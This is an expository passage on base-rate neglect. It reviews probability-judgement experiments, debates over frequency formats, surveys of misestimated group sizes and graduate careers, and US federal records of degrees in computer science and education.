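Icek Ajzen proposed in 1977 that people use information that seems to cause an outcome and disregard information that only helps to predict it. His participants judged whether a student had passed an exam. They used the pass rate more when it reflected how hard the exam was than when it only reflected how many successful students a researcher had chosen to interview. In *The Role of Causality in Judgment under Uncertainty* (2007), Krynski and Tenenbaum applied a similar idea to a problem about breast cancer screening. More people solved it when the problem said that harmless cysts caused the false alarms than when it only gave a false-alarm rate. Krynski and Tenenbaum suggested that people first work out what causes what and then try to match each number to one of those causes, so a number without a cause is easy to misuse.

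Seeing causes can also mislead people. In another of Bar-Hillel's problems, 80% of adults say that they dream and 20% say that they never do, and in close to 70% of married couples both partners are of the same type. Mrs. X never dreams. When asked for the probability that her husband never dreams either, people gave a median answer of 70%. But if people married without any regard to dreaming, both partners would be dreamers in 64% of couples and non-dreamers in 4%, so 68% would match by chance. Knowing Mrs. X's type therefore barely changes the probability for her husband, which stays at about the base rate of 20%. People ignored the base rate because the 70% sounds like a tendency to marry someone similar.

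### Counts instead of percentages

Problems about medical tests also have known answers. In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. Participants had to estimate the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing is known about the person's symptoms. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the others test positive too, so the chance is about 2%. Only 18% of participants gave this answer, and 45% said 95%.

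Cosmides and Tooby repeated the problem with students at Stanford University. Students given the original wording did no better than those at Harvard, with 3 of 25 answering 2% and 14 answering 95%. Another 25 read a version in which 1 in every 1,000 Americans had the disease and 50 in every 1,000 healthy people tested positive. They were asked how many of the people who test positive in a random sample of 1,000 would have the disease. Of these students, 14 were right and only one answered 95%. A third group of 25 first answered some simpler questions, such as how many healthy people would test positive, and 19 of them got the final answer right.

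The new wording also explained what a false positive is, said that the test never misses a case, and made it clear that the sample was random, all of which the original left vague. These changes could have caused the improvement. But when Cosmides and Tooby clarified the problem without using counts, performance didn't rise nearly as much. They concluded that giving the information as counts and asking for a count in reply mattered most. In their best condition, 92% of students were right. They argued that the mind evolved to handle frequencies, because people have always encountered events as individual cases and only recently as percentages.

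In one of the largest studies of the period, by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, the success rate was smaller but still substantial. People given frequencies worked out the exact answer in about half of the cases, Gigerenzer reports in *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?* He illustrates the method with the HIV test he needed for an American green card. On the figures he had, 0.02% of German men carried the virus, and the test was positive for 99% of carriers and 0.5% of other men. Out of 10,000 men, two would have the virus and test positive, and about 50 others would also test positive. So about 4% of the men with positive results (2 of 52) would be infected, a calculation he could do while driving.

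The counts 2 and 50 already reflect how rare the virus is, so a person only has to divide 2 by their sum. But if infections have doubled since the figures were produced, the right answer is 4 out of 54, or about 7%. A person who knows the base rate separately can replace it, but someone who has only heard "2 out of 52" may not notice that it depends on an old base rate.

Kahneman and Tversky replied to Gigerenzer in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They said he had misrepresented their position, and they rejected his claim that errors disappear when people think about frequencies, because people's estimates of frequencies can also be badly and systematically wrong. Both sides can be right about their own evidence. Counts make the arithmetic easier when someone supplies them, but in daily life people usually have to supply their own, and any error in those counts carries over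 into their answer.

People also make mistakes when problems use counts. *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, an analysis of answers to 19 problems, found that people reacted too strongly to the false-alarm rate when it was a percentage. When the problems used natural frequencies, people made the opposite mistake and hardly reacted to it.

A question about groups can produce better reasoning than a question about an individual, even when no figures are supplied. Cosmides and Tooby describe a 1978 experiment in which McCauley and Stitt asked people to estimate percentages such as the percentage of Germans who are efficient, the percentage of all people who are efficient, and the percentage of efficient people who are German. Bayes' rule connects these numbers, so some can be calculated from the others. The calculated percentages had a correlation of 0.91 with the ones people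 gave directly. By contrast, people who ranked Tom W.'s likely fields of study ignored the sizes of the fields. But estimates can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, and the correlation could be high even if all of them were too high or too low.

### Rates learned from experience

In everyday life, people are more likely to see a lot of cabs than to read that 15% of cabs are Green. In an analysis of 604 experiments, *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) argue that the difference between seeing events and reading about them helps to explain why psychologists' opinion changed suddenly. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments had concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. Seven years later, Tversky and Kahneman argued that people rely on rules of thumb that can lead to serious errors. Many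 of the earlier experiments let people learn by watching events unfold, while after 1974 most researchers described a situation in words and asked one question about it.

There is some evidence that people are good at learning frequencies from experience. Cosmides and Tooby cite studies in which people remembered, without trying to, how often things had occurred, even while doing something else, and seven- and eight-year-olds did as well as adults. Koehler's review of the literature, *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996), found that base rates influence judgements more when people have learned them implicitly, by encountering cases.

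However, feedback doesn't reliably stop people neglecting base rates. In *Mental Models and Learning* (2024), Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel had people repeat a problem structured like the cab problem many times, learning the true outcome each time. Some were told the base rate and the accuracy of the evidence at the start, while others had only the outcomes to learn from. Those who were told the numbers kept neglecting the base rate for a long time, although the outcomes kept showing that their answers were too high. People without the numbers ended up closer to the correct answer. Esponda and colleagues suggest that people who think they understand a problem feel sure of their first answer and pay little attention to feedback.

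This result suggests that people could keep using an old figure because, once told how popular a subject is, they may feel no need to notice how many students now take it. The experiment didn't test this, though, since the numbers it gave people were correct and their mistake was in how they used them.

Learning from cases may also cause its own error. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, proposes that people also allow too little for how common the evidence is, so a sign they see often seems more informative than a rare sign that predicts the outcome equally well. No experiment has yet tested the central prediction, that people can underweight the base rate of the evidence independently of the base rate of the outcome.

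### A wider range of problems

Ignoring the base rate causes the largest errors in problems like the Harvard problem, which combine a very rare condition with a very accurate test. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence for neglect comes from such problems. They tested people on a much wider range of base rates and accuracies and found the same signs of neglect, which counters the suspicion that extreme numbers had created the effect.

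They also looked at each person separately, and this did change the usual picture. One group of participants almost entirely ignored the base rate, and the other used it almost fully. A model in which people add up the numbers, each with its own weight, best described the first group, and Bayes' rule best described the second.

An average weight may therefore describe hardly anyone. When Americans answered the engineer problem in 2025, the average answer moved just under half as far as Bayes' rule required. Everyone might have given the base rate a weight of about 0.4, but the average would be the same if just under half of the participants had moved the whole way and the rest hadn't moved at all. An out-of-date figure would slightly mislead everyone in the first case, but in the second it would fully mislead those who reason correctly and not affect the others.

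Good averages can hide large individual errors in other problems too. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports an experiment with problems whose correct answers were 25%, 50% and 75%. The median answers were 25%, 50% and 60%, but individual answers were off by an average of 20 percentage points.

### Koehler's critique

By the mid-1990s textbooks often stated flatly that people ignore base rates. Koehler argued that psychologists had oversold this claim in three respects. First, he found that people almost always use base rates to some degree, as participants did even in the engineer experiment. How much they use them depends on the structure of the task and how people picture it. Second, he argued that few real problems fit the narrow form of Bayes' rule that psychologists treated as the standard of good judgement. Third, he criticised the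 experiments for giving people clean, reliable figures, when real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and liable to change.

The journal published Koehler's article with replies from other researchers, many of whom accepted a large part of it. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) calls the critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defends both laboratory experiments and Bayes' rule as a standard. *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996) goes further than Koehler. It argues that the fallacy depends on a type of experiment that labels one piece of information as the base rate and another as evidence about the individual. Information in real situations may not divide up this clearly, in which case it may be unclear what neglecting the base rate would mean.

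Gigerenzer's commentary adds that psychologists trying to show that people fail to use Bayes' rule didn't use it themselves. They used significance tests, which ignore how likely a hypothesis was to begin with. This is a stronger criticism of the researchers than a defence of their participants, since a person who answers 80% in the cab problem is mistaken whichever statistics the experimenter uses.

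Researchers disagree about whether people use base rates partly because they compare the results with different standards. If people give base rates a weight of 0.4, a researcher who expects complete neglect (a weight of 0) will report that people use them, while a researcher who expects people to follow Bayes' rule (a weight of 1) will report neglect. The evidence fits both descriptions. Koehler was right to reject the textbook claim that people ignore base rates, but the cab problem, the suicide problem and the Harvard result show that neglect can still be nearly complete.

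In another reply, the psychologist David Funder made a point more relevant to out-of-date figures. In experiments on base rates, the stated figure is true by definition. If the experimenter says that 30 of the 100 people are engineers, using that figure can only improve a judgement. Funder noted that researchers who study stereotypes also look at people who apply a belief about a group to one of its members, but assume that the belief is false and that any influence it has is harmful. He concluded that people should use such a belief when it is accurate and not otherwise, and that psychologists therefore need to find out how accurate people's beliefs about groups are. Experiments that supply the base rate can't measure that accuracy.

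### Advice from a tool trained on the wrong proportions

One recent experiment involves a misleading base rate, although the participants didn't hold it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in Britain to diagnose imaginary patients from lists of vague symptoms, choosing between the common cold, influenza and dengue, a tropical disease spread by mosquitoes. They read in the instructions that the cold was the most prevalent human disease, influenza was common, and dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. For each patient, the participants chose a disease, saw advice from an AI tool, and could then change their answer.

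Each participant used two versions of the tool, each for 60 patients. The researchers had trained the first on equal numbers of the three diseases and the second on data in which about nine cases in ten were dengue. They picked the patients so that each version gave correct advice exactly half the time. The versions therefore differed mainly in the kind of mistake they made, with the second suggesting dengue too often.

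Before any advice, people chose dengue about 0.63 times as often as the common cold. Von Felten and colleagues saw little sign of base-rate neglect in this, because people did choose dengue less often. But it looks like severe neglect by the standard of the figures in the instructions. A person who took those figures seriously would almost never choose dengue when the symptoms fit both diseases about equally well. However, the researchers had generated equal numbers of imaginary patients with each disease, so the stated base rates were wrong for these patients, and a person who ignored them wasn't necessarily less accurate.

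The advice clearly affected people's choices. The results imply that after seeing it, people chose dengue about half as often as the cold with the balanced tool, and slightly more often than the cold with the dengue-heavy tool. With the dengue-heavy tool, people also chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even before seeing the advice for a new patient. They seem to have learned the tool's base rate without being told it. However, they trusted this tool less. When their first choice was wrong and the tool was right, they switched to its answer 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool.

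Von Felten and colleagues give the example of a screening tool that learned from patients during a dengue outbreak and stayed in use after the outbreak ended, so its base rate would be out of date. In their experiment, however, the proportions were wrong from the start and did not change. The sample was small, and the researchers decided to analyse changes across the trials only after registering their plan, so the gradual drift towards dengue needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

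### When the true frequency changes

Other experiments change the true frequency while people are watching. In *The Perception of Probability* (2014), Gallistel and colleagues showed people a long series of draws from a box of coloured circles and asked them to keep a slider at their current estimate of the proportion of one colour. The proportion changed from time to time without announcement. People's estimates were accurate over the full range of proportions, and they noticed large changes quickly. They left the slider alone for a while and then moved it in a jump, rather than adjusting it a little after every draw as a running average would. Sometimes they reported a change and later decided it hadn't happened.

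In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), Massey and Wu showed participants a series of red and blue balls that came from one source at first and might switch to another. The participants knew how likely a switch was and how different the two sources were, and they estimated the chance that the switch had already happened. They were too slow to accept a change when changes were likely and the balls gave clear evidence, and too quick to see one when changes were rare and the evidence was weak. Massey and Wu argue that people respond mainly to the balls in front of them and make too little allowance for the environment that produces them. This is much like base-rate neglect, with the frequency of change as the neglected base rate.

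How soon someone can notice a change in student numbers depends first on how much evidence they have. In the imaginary city, computer science grew from 100 students to 300 while education stayed at 900, so computer science's share of the two fields rose from 10% to 25%. Suppose someone meets students from these fields at random and starts out thinking a change is as likely as not. Each computer science student they meet multiplies the odds of a change by 2.5 (25% divided by 10%), and each education student multiplies them by about 0.83 (75% divided by 90%). Even someone who makes no mistakes would need to meet about 32 students, on average, to become 95% sure of the change. Most people don't meet 32 random students in a year, and the students they do meet, such as their children's friends, are far from a random sample. Laboratory participants see hundreds of random draws within an hour, so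 their speed is a poor guide to how quickly people notice social changes.

Forgetting can be an advantage when base rates change, because it keeps people from using out-of-date figures, such as the share of students who took computer science in 1990. In a reply to Koehler based on ecology and evolution, Ginzburg, Janson and Ferson argue that an animal in a rapidly changing environment does best to estimate its chances of finding food from recent experience alone. They suggest that this may be one reason why people aren't better at collecting and remembering frequencies.

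These experiments don't test how people use an old figure. Participants watch the draws and have to detect a change, whereas someone who remembers a statistic has to guess whether it has changed since. No experiment seems to have varied the age of a stated base rate, for instance by telling one group that a figure is from last year and another that the same figure is thirty years old.

Some experiments have varied the quality of the base rate in other ways. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* compares problems in which the base rate was a valid guide with problems in which it wasn't. Where the personality description pointed the other way, people followed the base rate in 46% of answers when it was valid and 26% when it was invalid, so they were somewhat sensitive to its quality. But people who followed base rates in one kind of problem also tended to follow them in the other, as if some had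 adopted a habit of going with the numbers. If this carries over to old figures, the people most likely to use base rates would also be the most likely to use them when they no longer apply.

An experiment on the age of population figures would also need a standard for how much to discount an old figure, and the right discount can be small. Suppose the old odds of computer science against education are 1 to 9, and they are equally likely to have since tripled to 1 to 3 or fallen to 1 to 27. The chance of computer science is then either 25% or about 3.6%, which averages to 14%, or odds of 1 to 6. Giving the old odds a weight of about 0.8 would produce the same result. So even someone who thinks the figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction should still give it most of its weight. Justifying a larger correction depends on knowing which way the numbers have moved.

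## Surveys of what people believe the frequencies are

Outside the laboratory, people usually aren't told the base rate, so they rely on their own estimates. Researchers can check these estimates by asking people how common something is and comparing their answers with official counts. The errors are fairly predictable, but their causes are less clear, and out-of-date knowledge is only one possible explanation.

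### What graduates go on to do

The most detailed evidence about students concerns the jobs they expect after college. Conlon and Patel's *What Jobs Come to Mind?* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, published online June 2026) examined whether first-year students in the United States know which jobs different degrees lead to. The base rate here is the share of people with a given major, or main subject, who work in a given job.

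Part of their evidence comes from the Freshman Survey, which asks students across the country at the start of college for their probable major and career. Conlon and Patel compared the answers of about nine million students who started college between 1976 and 2015 with the jobs that graduates born in the same years held in their mid-thirties. In a 2023 draft of the article, they report that 11.1% of first-years expected to become doctors, while 2.8% of graduates were doctors. For writers and journalists, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. In teaching and business, the share of graduates was much higher than the share of first-years who had expected those jobs.

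The term "probable career" is ambiguous, though. A student who sees a 30% chance of becoming a doctor and a smaller chance of any other career may well write down "doctor" without making a mistake. Students may also know the odds and think they will beat them.

Conlon and Patel surveyed 755 first-year students at Ohio State University who had not yet chosen a major. The students estimated what percentage of Americans aged 30 to 50 with a given major worked in each of nine careers, worked in some other job, or did not work for pay, and the answers had to add up to 100. Because the question was about other people, the students' confidence in their own talents shouldn't affect their answers. Each student answered for four majors, including two picked at random from those they were less likely to choose, so the results don't just reflect the hopes of students drawn to a subject.

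The table compares both sets of answers with the real shares. The figures are from the published article, as the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes them, except the Ohio State estimate for doctors, which follows from the 2023 draft.

| Major | Best-known job | First-years with this major who expected the job | Ohio State students' average estimate for all graduates | Actual share |
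|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | Artist | 65% | 53% | 17% |
| Biology | Doctor | 63% | 34% | 23% |
| Psychology | Counsellor | 62% | 43% | 21% |
| Communications or journalism | Writer or journalist | 42% | 47% | 4% |
| Political science | Lawyer | not given | 38% | 16% |

For nine of the ten groups of majors, students overestimated how many graduates had the best-known job. The exception was nursing, but there they overestimated another well-known job, thinking that 23% of nursing graduates worked as doctors when the real figure is 4%. Students overestimated how many education graduates teach and underestimated how many graduates of other subjects do. They also underestimated how many graduates were out of paid work. For every major, the average student put the figure at 4% or less, when it was at least 9%.

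Conlon and Patel used a regression to separate two kinds of error. When the true share of graduates in a job rose by 10 percentage points, the students' estimates rose by only about 5, so in general they overestimated rare jobs and underestimated common ones. Their estimates were also 29 points higher if the job was the one most distinctive of the major. This second error was about 20 points among adults recruited online and paid for accurate answers, so it isn't limited to 18-year-olds or to people with no incentive to be accurate.

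### Why distinctive jobs seem common

Conlon and Patel take their definition of a stereotype from Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, in *Stereotypes*, a 2016 article that turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea of representativeness into a formula. To find how representative a characteristic is of a group, divide its share inside the group by its share outside:

representativeness = share within the group ÷ share among everyone else

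A characteristic can score highly and still be rare. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but that is a far higher share than in most countries, so red hair is part of the stereotype.

Take 100 psychology graduates and 100 graduates of other subjects, with invented figures.

| Job | Psychology graduates | Other graduates | Representativeness for psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 20 | 1 | 20 |
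| Teaching | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Business | 50 | 69 | 0.7 |

In an early version of the model, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2014) assumed that a person thinking about a group recalls only its most representative types. Someone who recalls two of the three jobs will forget the 50 people in business, because business, though the most common job, does least to set psychology graduates apart. They will think only of the 20 counsellors and 30 teachers and conclude that 40% of psychology graduates are counsellors, when the true share is 20%. Someone who recalls only one job will think that all the graduates are counsellors.

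The comparison group matters as much as the group itself. If the other 100 people had studied social work, and 40 of them were counsellors and 10 were teachers, teaching would become the most representative job for psychology, with a score of 3, even though nothing about the psychology graduates had changed. A belief of this kind can therefore be wrong even when the facts behind it are current, so newer facts won't necessarily correct it.

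The ratio of 20 for counselling is also a likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly being a counsellor points to a psychology degree, not how often a psychology degree leads to counselling. Conlon and Patel mention base-rate neglect as another possible source of the students' errors. If it is one, the two subjects of this reference are more closely related than they look, because neglecting one base rate (how few counsellors there are) could produce a wrong figure for another.

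Their preferred explanation is memory. In their model, students judge how common a career path is by how easily they can think of someone who followed it, and people with distinctive jobs are the easiest to think of. They tested this in 2021 by asking 894 Ohio State students about three role models, who most often included a parent. For each role model with a particular combination of major and job, a student's estimate for that combination was about 3 points higher, or 6 points if the job was the stereotypical one. Students already overestimated the stereotypical jobs, so those who knew someone in such a job tended to give less accurate answers. This counts against the explanation that, for example, people with a journalist in the family just know more about journalism. The model also predicts that knowing someone with the same job but a different degree lowers the estimate, which held for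 stereotypical jobs but not for the rest.

The published article adds a test of mental associations. According to the plan that Conlon and Patel (2025) registered, people sorted words for subjects and occupations into groups, and the researchers measured whether they were faster when a subject shared a group with its typical job. People with stronger associations also had more exaggerated beliefs. This fits the theory, but someone who believes that most psychology graduates become counsellors would presumably sort the words quickly too.

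It isn't clear why such large errors persist when students have so much at stake. One reason may be that the students who were most confident in their estimates exaggerated the most, and confident people have little reason to check. Conversable Economist suggests, based on what it calls casual empiricism, that the teaching staff who advise students often don't know the figures either.

### Telling students the real figures

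In a second survey in 2021, Conlon and Patel tried to correct these beliefs. They gave a randomly chosen half of the students the real distribution of careers for the two majors each student thought they were most likely to choose. The other half answered questions about their classes. The 2023 draft gives the detailed results.

Students who had overestimated the share of their first-choice major's graduates working in its typical job put their own chance of graduating in that major 3.6 percentage points lower than similar students in the control group did. Students who had underestimated the share also gave a lower chance, by 2.9 points, even though the correction was good news for them. This second effect is only borderline significant, but it suggests that something besides the correction lowered their estimates, perhaps seeing how many other things graduates do.

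The results are clearer for majors that Conlon and Patel call risky, such as art and psychology, where few graduates get the typical job and the alternatives pay badly. Students who had overestimated how many graduates of one of these majors get the typical job lowered their chance of graduating in it by 7.5 points, while those who had underestimated this hardly changed theirs. However, only 168 students had a risky first choice.

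Changes in behaviour were harder to detect. Over the next two semesters, the information led overestimators to take about 0.3 fewer classes in their first-choice major and underestimators to take about 0.2 more, when the control group took 2.4 on average. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the difference between them was borderline significant. The 2026 article, however, reports significant effects on the classes and majors students enrolled in, as well as on their intentions. According to Conversable Economist, the informed students tended to stay undecided longer and to end up in a different major from the one they had been leaning towards.

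After seeing the correct figures, students lowered their estimates of their own chance of getting the typical job by about 3 points for every 10 points by which they had overestimated the chance for graduates in general. Some students may have good reasons to expect to do better than average. However, that probably doesn't explain why most of them revised so little, because before seeing the figures they had given much the same estimates for themselves as for other graduates. Giving people a newer base rate may therefore correct only part of the error that the old one caused.

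### The sizes of population groups

Surveys about the size of population groups produce even larger errors. In two polls by the research company YouGov, Americans guessed what percentage of adults belonged to each of 43 groups. The average guess for transgender people was 21%, while the true figure was 0.6%. People generally underestimate large groups. YouGov repeated part of the exercise with 3,906 Americans in spring 2025 and got similar results.

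Many commentators take such numbers as evidence of ignorance or fear, and there is some research behind this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* describes work by Rebecca Ponce de Leon, Jacqueline Rifkin and Richard Larrick, who found that people overestimate the presence of groups they see as threatening their values. But fear can't explain another YouGov result, reported in Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are*. On average, Americans thought that 30% of the country lived in New York City, when the real figure is 3%. The average estimate and the real figure for gay men and lesbians were also 30% and 3%.

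David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis proposed in 2018 that most of the pattern has nothing to do with the particular groups. People who are unsure of a proportion hedge, moving their answer from their own rough impression towards whatever size they would expect a group to have. Hedging is reasonable for someone with poor information, in the same way that it is reasonable to guess a stranger's height as close to average. A simple version of the idea uses odds, with an exponent g for how far people trust their impression:

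stated odds = (real odds)^g × (expected odds)^(1 − g)

If people expect 50%, the expected odds are 1 and the second part drops out. An exponent of 0.25 then gives the following results.

| Group | Actual share of US adults | Average estimate | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men and lesbians | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| New York City residents | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual people | 4% | 29% | 31% |
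| Transgender people | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |

Four small groups are a weak test, and 0.25 was chosen to fit them. Still, that one value fits all four, with no allowance for how people feel about the groups. The same formula turns a true share of 90% into an estimate of 63%, so it also predicts the underestimates for large groups. Weisberg reports in *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* that Landy and colleagues, using a larger set of data, found no sign of bias about particular topics beyond what their model predicted.

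An average could also mislead here, because a guess can't go below 0%, so a few wild answers will pull up the average for a tiny group even if most people are about right. *The psychophysics of society* therefore looks at individuals, and concludes that hedging accounts for most of the error in their estimates as well. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) extended the argument in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

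Kardosh and Sklar (2026) argue in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* that hedging is only part of the explanation, and that people also notice and remember members of minorities more. They showed participants sets of faces and asked what proportion were Black. When the true figure was 45%, the average estimate was above 50%. If people expect a minority to be less than half of a population, hedging towards that expectation can't push their estimates above 50%. Participants also overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by more than a 25% share of White faces.

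Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones, and that the evidence for an extra social effect came from a single experiment. Kardosh and Sklar have since pointed to a preregistered replication of that experiment. However, participants in these experiments had just looked at the faces, whereas people guessing the number of transgender Americans have not just looked at a comparable group. Attention could therefore affect what people see but contribute little to the errors in national polls.

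Uncertainty seems to affect people's estimates for real places. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about the share of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country, and found that overestimates became more likely at each larger scale. People presumably know their own street better than the nation, so they hedge less about it. The tendency to overestimate also differed between racial groups, which a general rule doesn't explain by itself.

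Estimates aren't always pulled towards the middle, either. In *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice* (Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson, 2021), about 600 adults made 25 estimates about Great Britain. They seriously overestimated the numbers of gay people, Muslims and immigrants, but were reasonably accurate about vegetarians, who are also a small minority. I think hedging explains most of the general pattern, while attention, contact and attitudes shift the estimates for particular groups.

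When people divide a whole among nine fields of study, as the volunteers in 1973 did, the middle is an even split of 11% each, not 50%. A pull towards 11% would make computer science look too large and education too small.

### Old figures or plain mistakes

Hans Rosling, a Swedish professor of global health, popularised a different explanation, that many people have a picture of the world that was accurate decades ago. He, his son Ola Rosling and his daughter-in-law Anna Rosling Rönnlund founded Gapminder, which promotes the use of statistics about global development. In 2017 Gapminder asked about 12,000 people in 14 countries twelve questions, each with three possible answers. The family's book *Factfulness* (2018) reports that people got two right on average, compared with the four expected from random guessing.

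Only 13% of respondents knew that about 80% of the world's one-year-olds had been vaccinated against some disease (the other options were 20% and 50%). Only 7% knew that the proportion of people in extreme poverty had almost halved in the previous twenty years.

A score below chance means that people held beliefs that were wrong in the same direction, rather than merely guessing, but it doesn't mean that those beliefs were old. Rosling at first attributed the errors to people's failure to update their knowledge, but in *Factfulness* he put more of the blame on an appetite for dramatic and gloomy stories.

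One way to tell these explanations apart is to find the year in which a wrong answer would have been right. Around 1980 roughly a fifth of the world's infants received the standard childhood vaccines, so a person who answers 20% could be repeating something they learned then. Hedging can't explain that answer, because it would pull an estimate of 80% towards 50% but not below it. On the poverty question, however, some people answered that extreme poverty had almost doubled in twenty years. They can't have been remembering an old statistic, because historical estimates going back to the nineteenth century show no period in which the proportion did so.

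One match with a past figure is weak evidence that people are using old knowledge, because the world has mostly improved and a pessimistic guess would look the same. Someone who thinks that poor countries are hopeless will also choose 20%. The evidence would be stronger if people's wrong answers matched figures from roughly the same period, probably the one in which they were at school, and if older people gave older figures. There is no reason to expect pessimistic guesses to match a single period.

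Out-of-date figures do not explain most of the other errors in this section. New York City has never held much more than 6% of the US population, so the estimate of 30% was never correct. Journalism graduates may once have been more likely to become journalists than they are now, but the share would have to have been far higher for 47% to be an old figure. Conlon and Patel's long series is stronger evidence. They compared each generation of students' expectations with its own later careers, and found a gap that already existed in the 1970s and has hardly changed since. If students were relying on old figures, the gap should have widened when a career was shrinking and narrowed or reversed when it was growing.

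Student numbers would be a better subject for the test than world development, because some fields have grown while others have shrunk. The most useful case is a small field that has grown quickly, because people with out-of-date figures should underestimate its share, while people who hedge towards the middle should overestimate it. For a small field that has shrunk, both errors lead to overestimates, so the answers can't be used to tell them apart. None of the surveys above asked people for the current share of students in each field, so they don't show how out of date people's ideas about computer science and education are. Official degree records would provide the figures to check against.

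### From a stated figure to a judgement

Even an accurate survey of beliefs doesn't show how people use them. If people hedge when they state a number, a person who says 30% may have an impression much closer to 3%, and it is unclear which figure they would use to judge an individual. Suppose they have evidence about a stranger that is ten times as common among members of a group that makes up 3% of the population as among everyone else. With a base rate of 3%, the chance that the stranger belongs to the group is 24%. With a base rate of 30%, it is 81%.

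People may also have no fixed figure in mind. Conlon and Patel suggest that they form a belief when a question comes up, from whatever examples they can recall. If so, a survey asking what share of psychology graduates become counsellors would partly create the belief it measures. A student judging a shy friend who loves science fiction might never think about shares, and so would show base-rate neglect despite having given a pollster a good estimate the day before.

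Kardosh and Sklar report that participants who were told the true share of a minority supported diversity policies more than those who relied on their own impressions. This is evidence that correcting a figure can change attitudes, but the study measured support for policies rather than probability judgements about a person. To find out how much harm a wrong base rate does to those judgements, researchers would have to ask the same people for both the share and a judgement about an individual. Conlon and Patel came closest by asking students to estimate the careers of graduates in general and then their own, but the students had more information about themselves, and stronger hopes, than they would have had for anyone else.

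## Official records: how the share of students in each field has changed

American colleges report to the federal government how many degrees they award, and the National Center for Education Statistics publishes the counts by field. Its table runs from 1970-71, shortly before the Tom W. study came out, to 2021-22, so it can be used to check ideas about how common each field is.

The next table covers some of the years. Its last column gives the number of master's degrees in humanities and education, which Kahneman and Tversky treated as one field, for every master's degree in computer science.

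| Academic year | Computer science, share of bachelor's degrees | Education, share of bachelor's degrees | Humanities and education master's degrees per computer science master's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970-71 | 0.3% | 21.0% | 76.9 |
| 1975-76 | 0.6% | 16.7% | 62.7 |
| 1980-81 | 1.6% | 11.6% | 31.3 |
| 1985-86 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 13.6 |
| 1990-91 | 2.3% | 10.1% | 13.2 |
| 1995-96 | 2.1% | 9.0% | 13.8 |
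| 2000-01 | 3.5% | 8.5% | 10.0 |
| 2005-06 | 3.2% | 7.2% | 13.0 |
| 2010-11 | 2.5% | 6.1% | 12.4 |
| 2016-17 | 3.7% | 4.4% | 4.4 |
| 2021-22 | 5.4% | 4.4% | 4.1 |

In 1970-71, colleges awarded 74 bachelor's degrees in education for each one in computer science. Computer science overtook education in 2018-19, with 88,638 degrees compared with 83,952.

Between 1970-71 and 2021-22, education's share of bachelor's degrees fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, while the number of education degrees roughly halved, from 176,307 to 89,410. The rest of the fall in share came from growth in other fields, as the total number of bachelor's degrees rose 2.4 times. Among master's degrees, the number in education rose from 87,666 to 151,707, but its share dropped from 37.2% to 17.2%. Someone who sees as many trainee teachers as before could easily miss such a fall in share.

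The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science fell from 42,337 in 1985-86 to 24,506 ten years later, then recovered to 43,066 by 2010-11. Someone who learned in 1986 that about 4% of graduates had studied computer science, and kept using that figure, would have overestimated the field's share for most of the next thirty years and would underestimate it now.

At master's level, the ratio of humanities and education degrees to computer science degrees fell quickly until 1985-86 and then stayed between 10 and 14 for 25 years. It dropped again when the number of computer science master's degrees doubled, from 22,782 in 2012-13 to 46,553 in 2016-17, according to the National Center for Education Statistics.

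### The guesses of 1973 against the record

Kahneman and Tversky's volunteers guessed that 20% of graduate students were in humanities and education and 7% in computer science, a ratio of about 3 to 1. In 1970-71, humanities and education accounted for 44% of master's and doctor's degrees combined and computer science for 0.6%, a ratio of 77 to 1. These totals include law and medicine, as the volunteers' list did. Degrees are only a stand-in for first-year students, and computer science was growing, so the ratio among new students was probably lower, but it was still far above 3 to 1.

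The volunteers also thought computer science was more than twice the size of library science. In fact, library schools awarded 7,001 master's degrees in 1970-71, more than four times as many as computer science departments.

Hedging towards an even split can explain these errors, but out-of-date knowledge can't, because computer science had been even smaller in earlier years. The volunteers' ratio was too low by a factor of about 27, while the real ratio has changed by a factor of about 19 in the half century since. Their estimate was therefore less accurate for their own time than the official 1970-71 figure would have been for 2022.

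The record also makes the graduate students' ranking of Tom W. look worse. For computer science to be the better guess, people like Tom had to be 77 times as common among computer science students as among humanities and education students. The volunteers' figures implied that three times would be enough.

### Figures since 2022

Newer federal counts by field are hard to find. The 2025 edition of the National Center for Education Statistics' *Digest of Education Statistics* gives total degrees up to 2023-24 but does not break them down by field. The 2024 edition breaks degrees down by race and sex, but not by field.

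The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science has highest increase in bachelors earners* reports that 112,720 people earned a bachelor's degree in computer and information sciences in 2022-23, up from 51,696 nine years earlier. The National Center for Education Statistics counts 1,965,343 bachelor's degrees in all fields that year, so the share would be about 5.7%. This is approximate because the first figure counts people and the second counts degrees.

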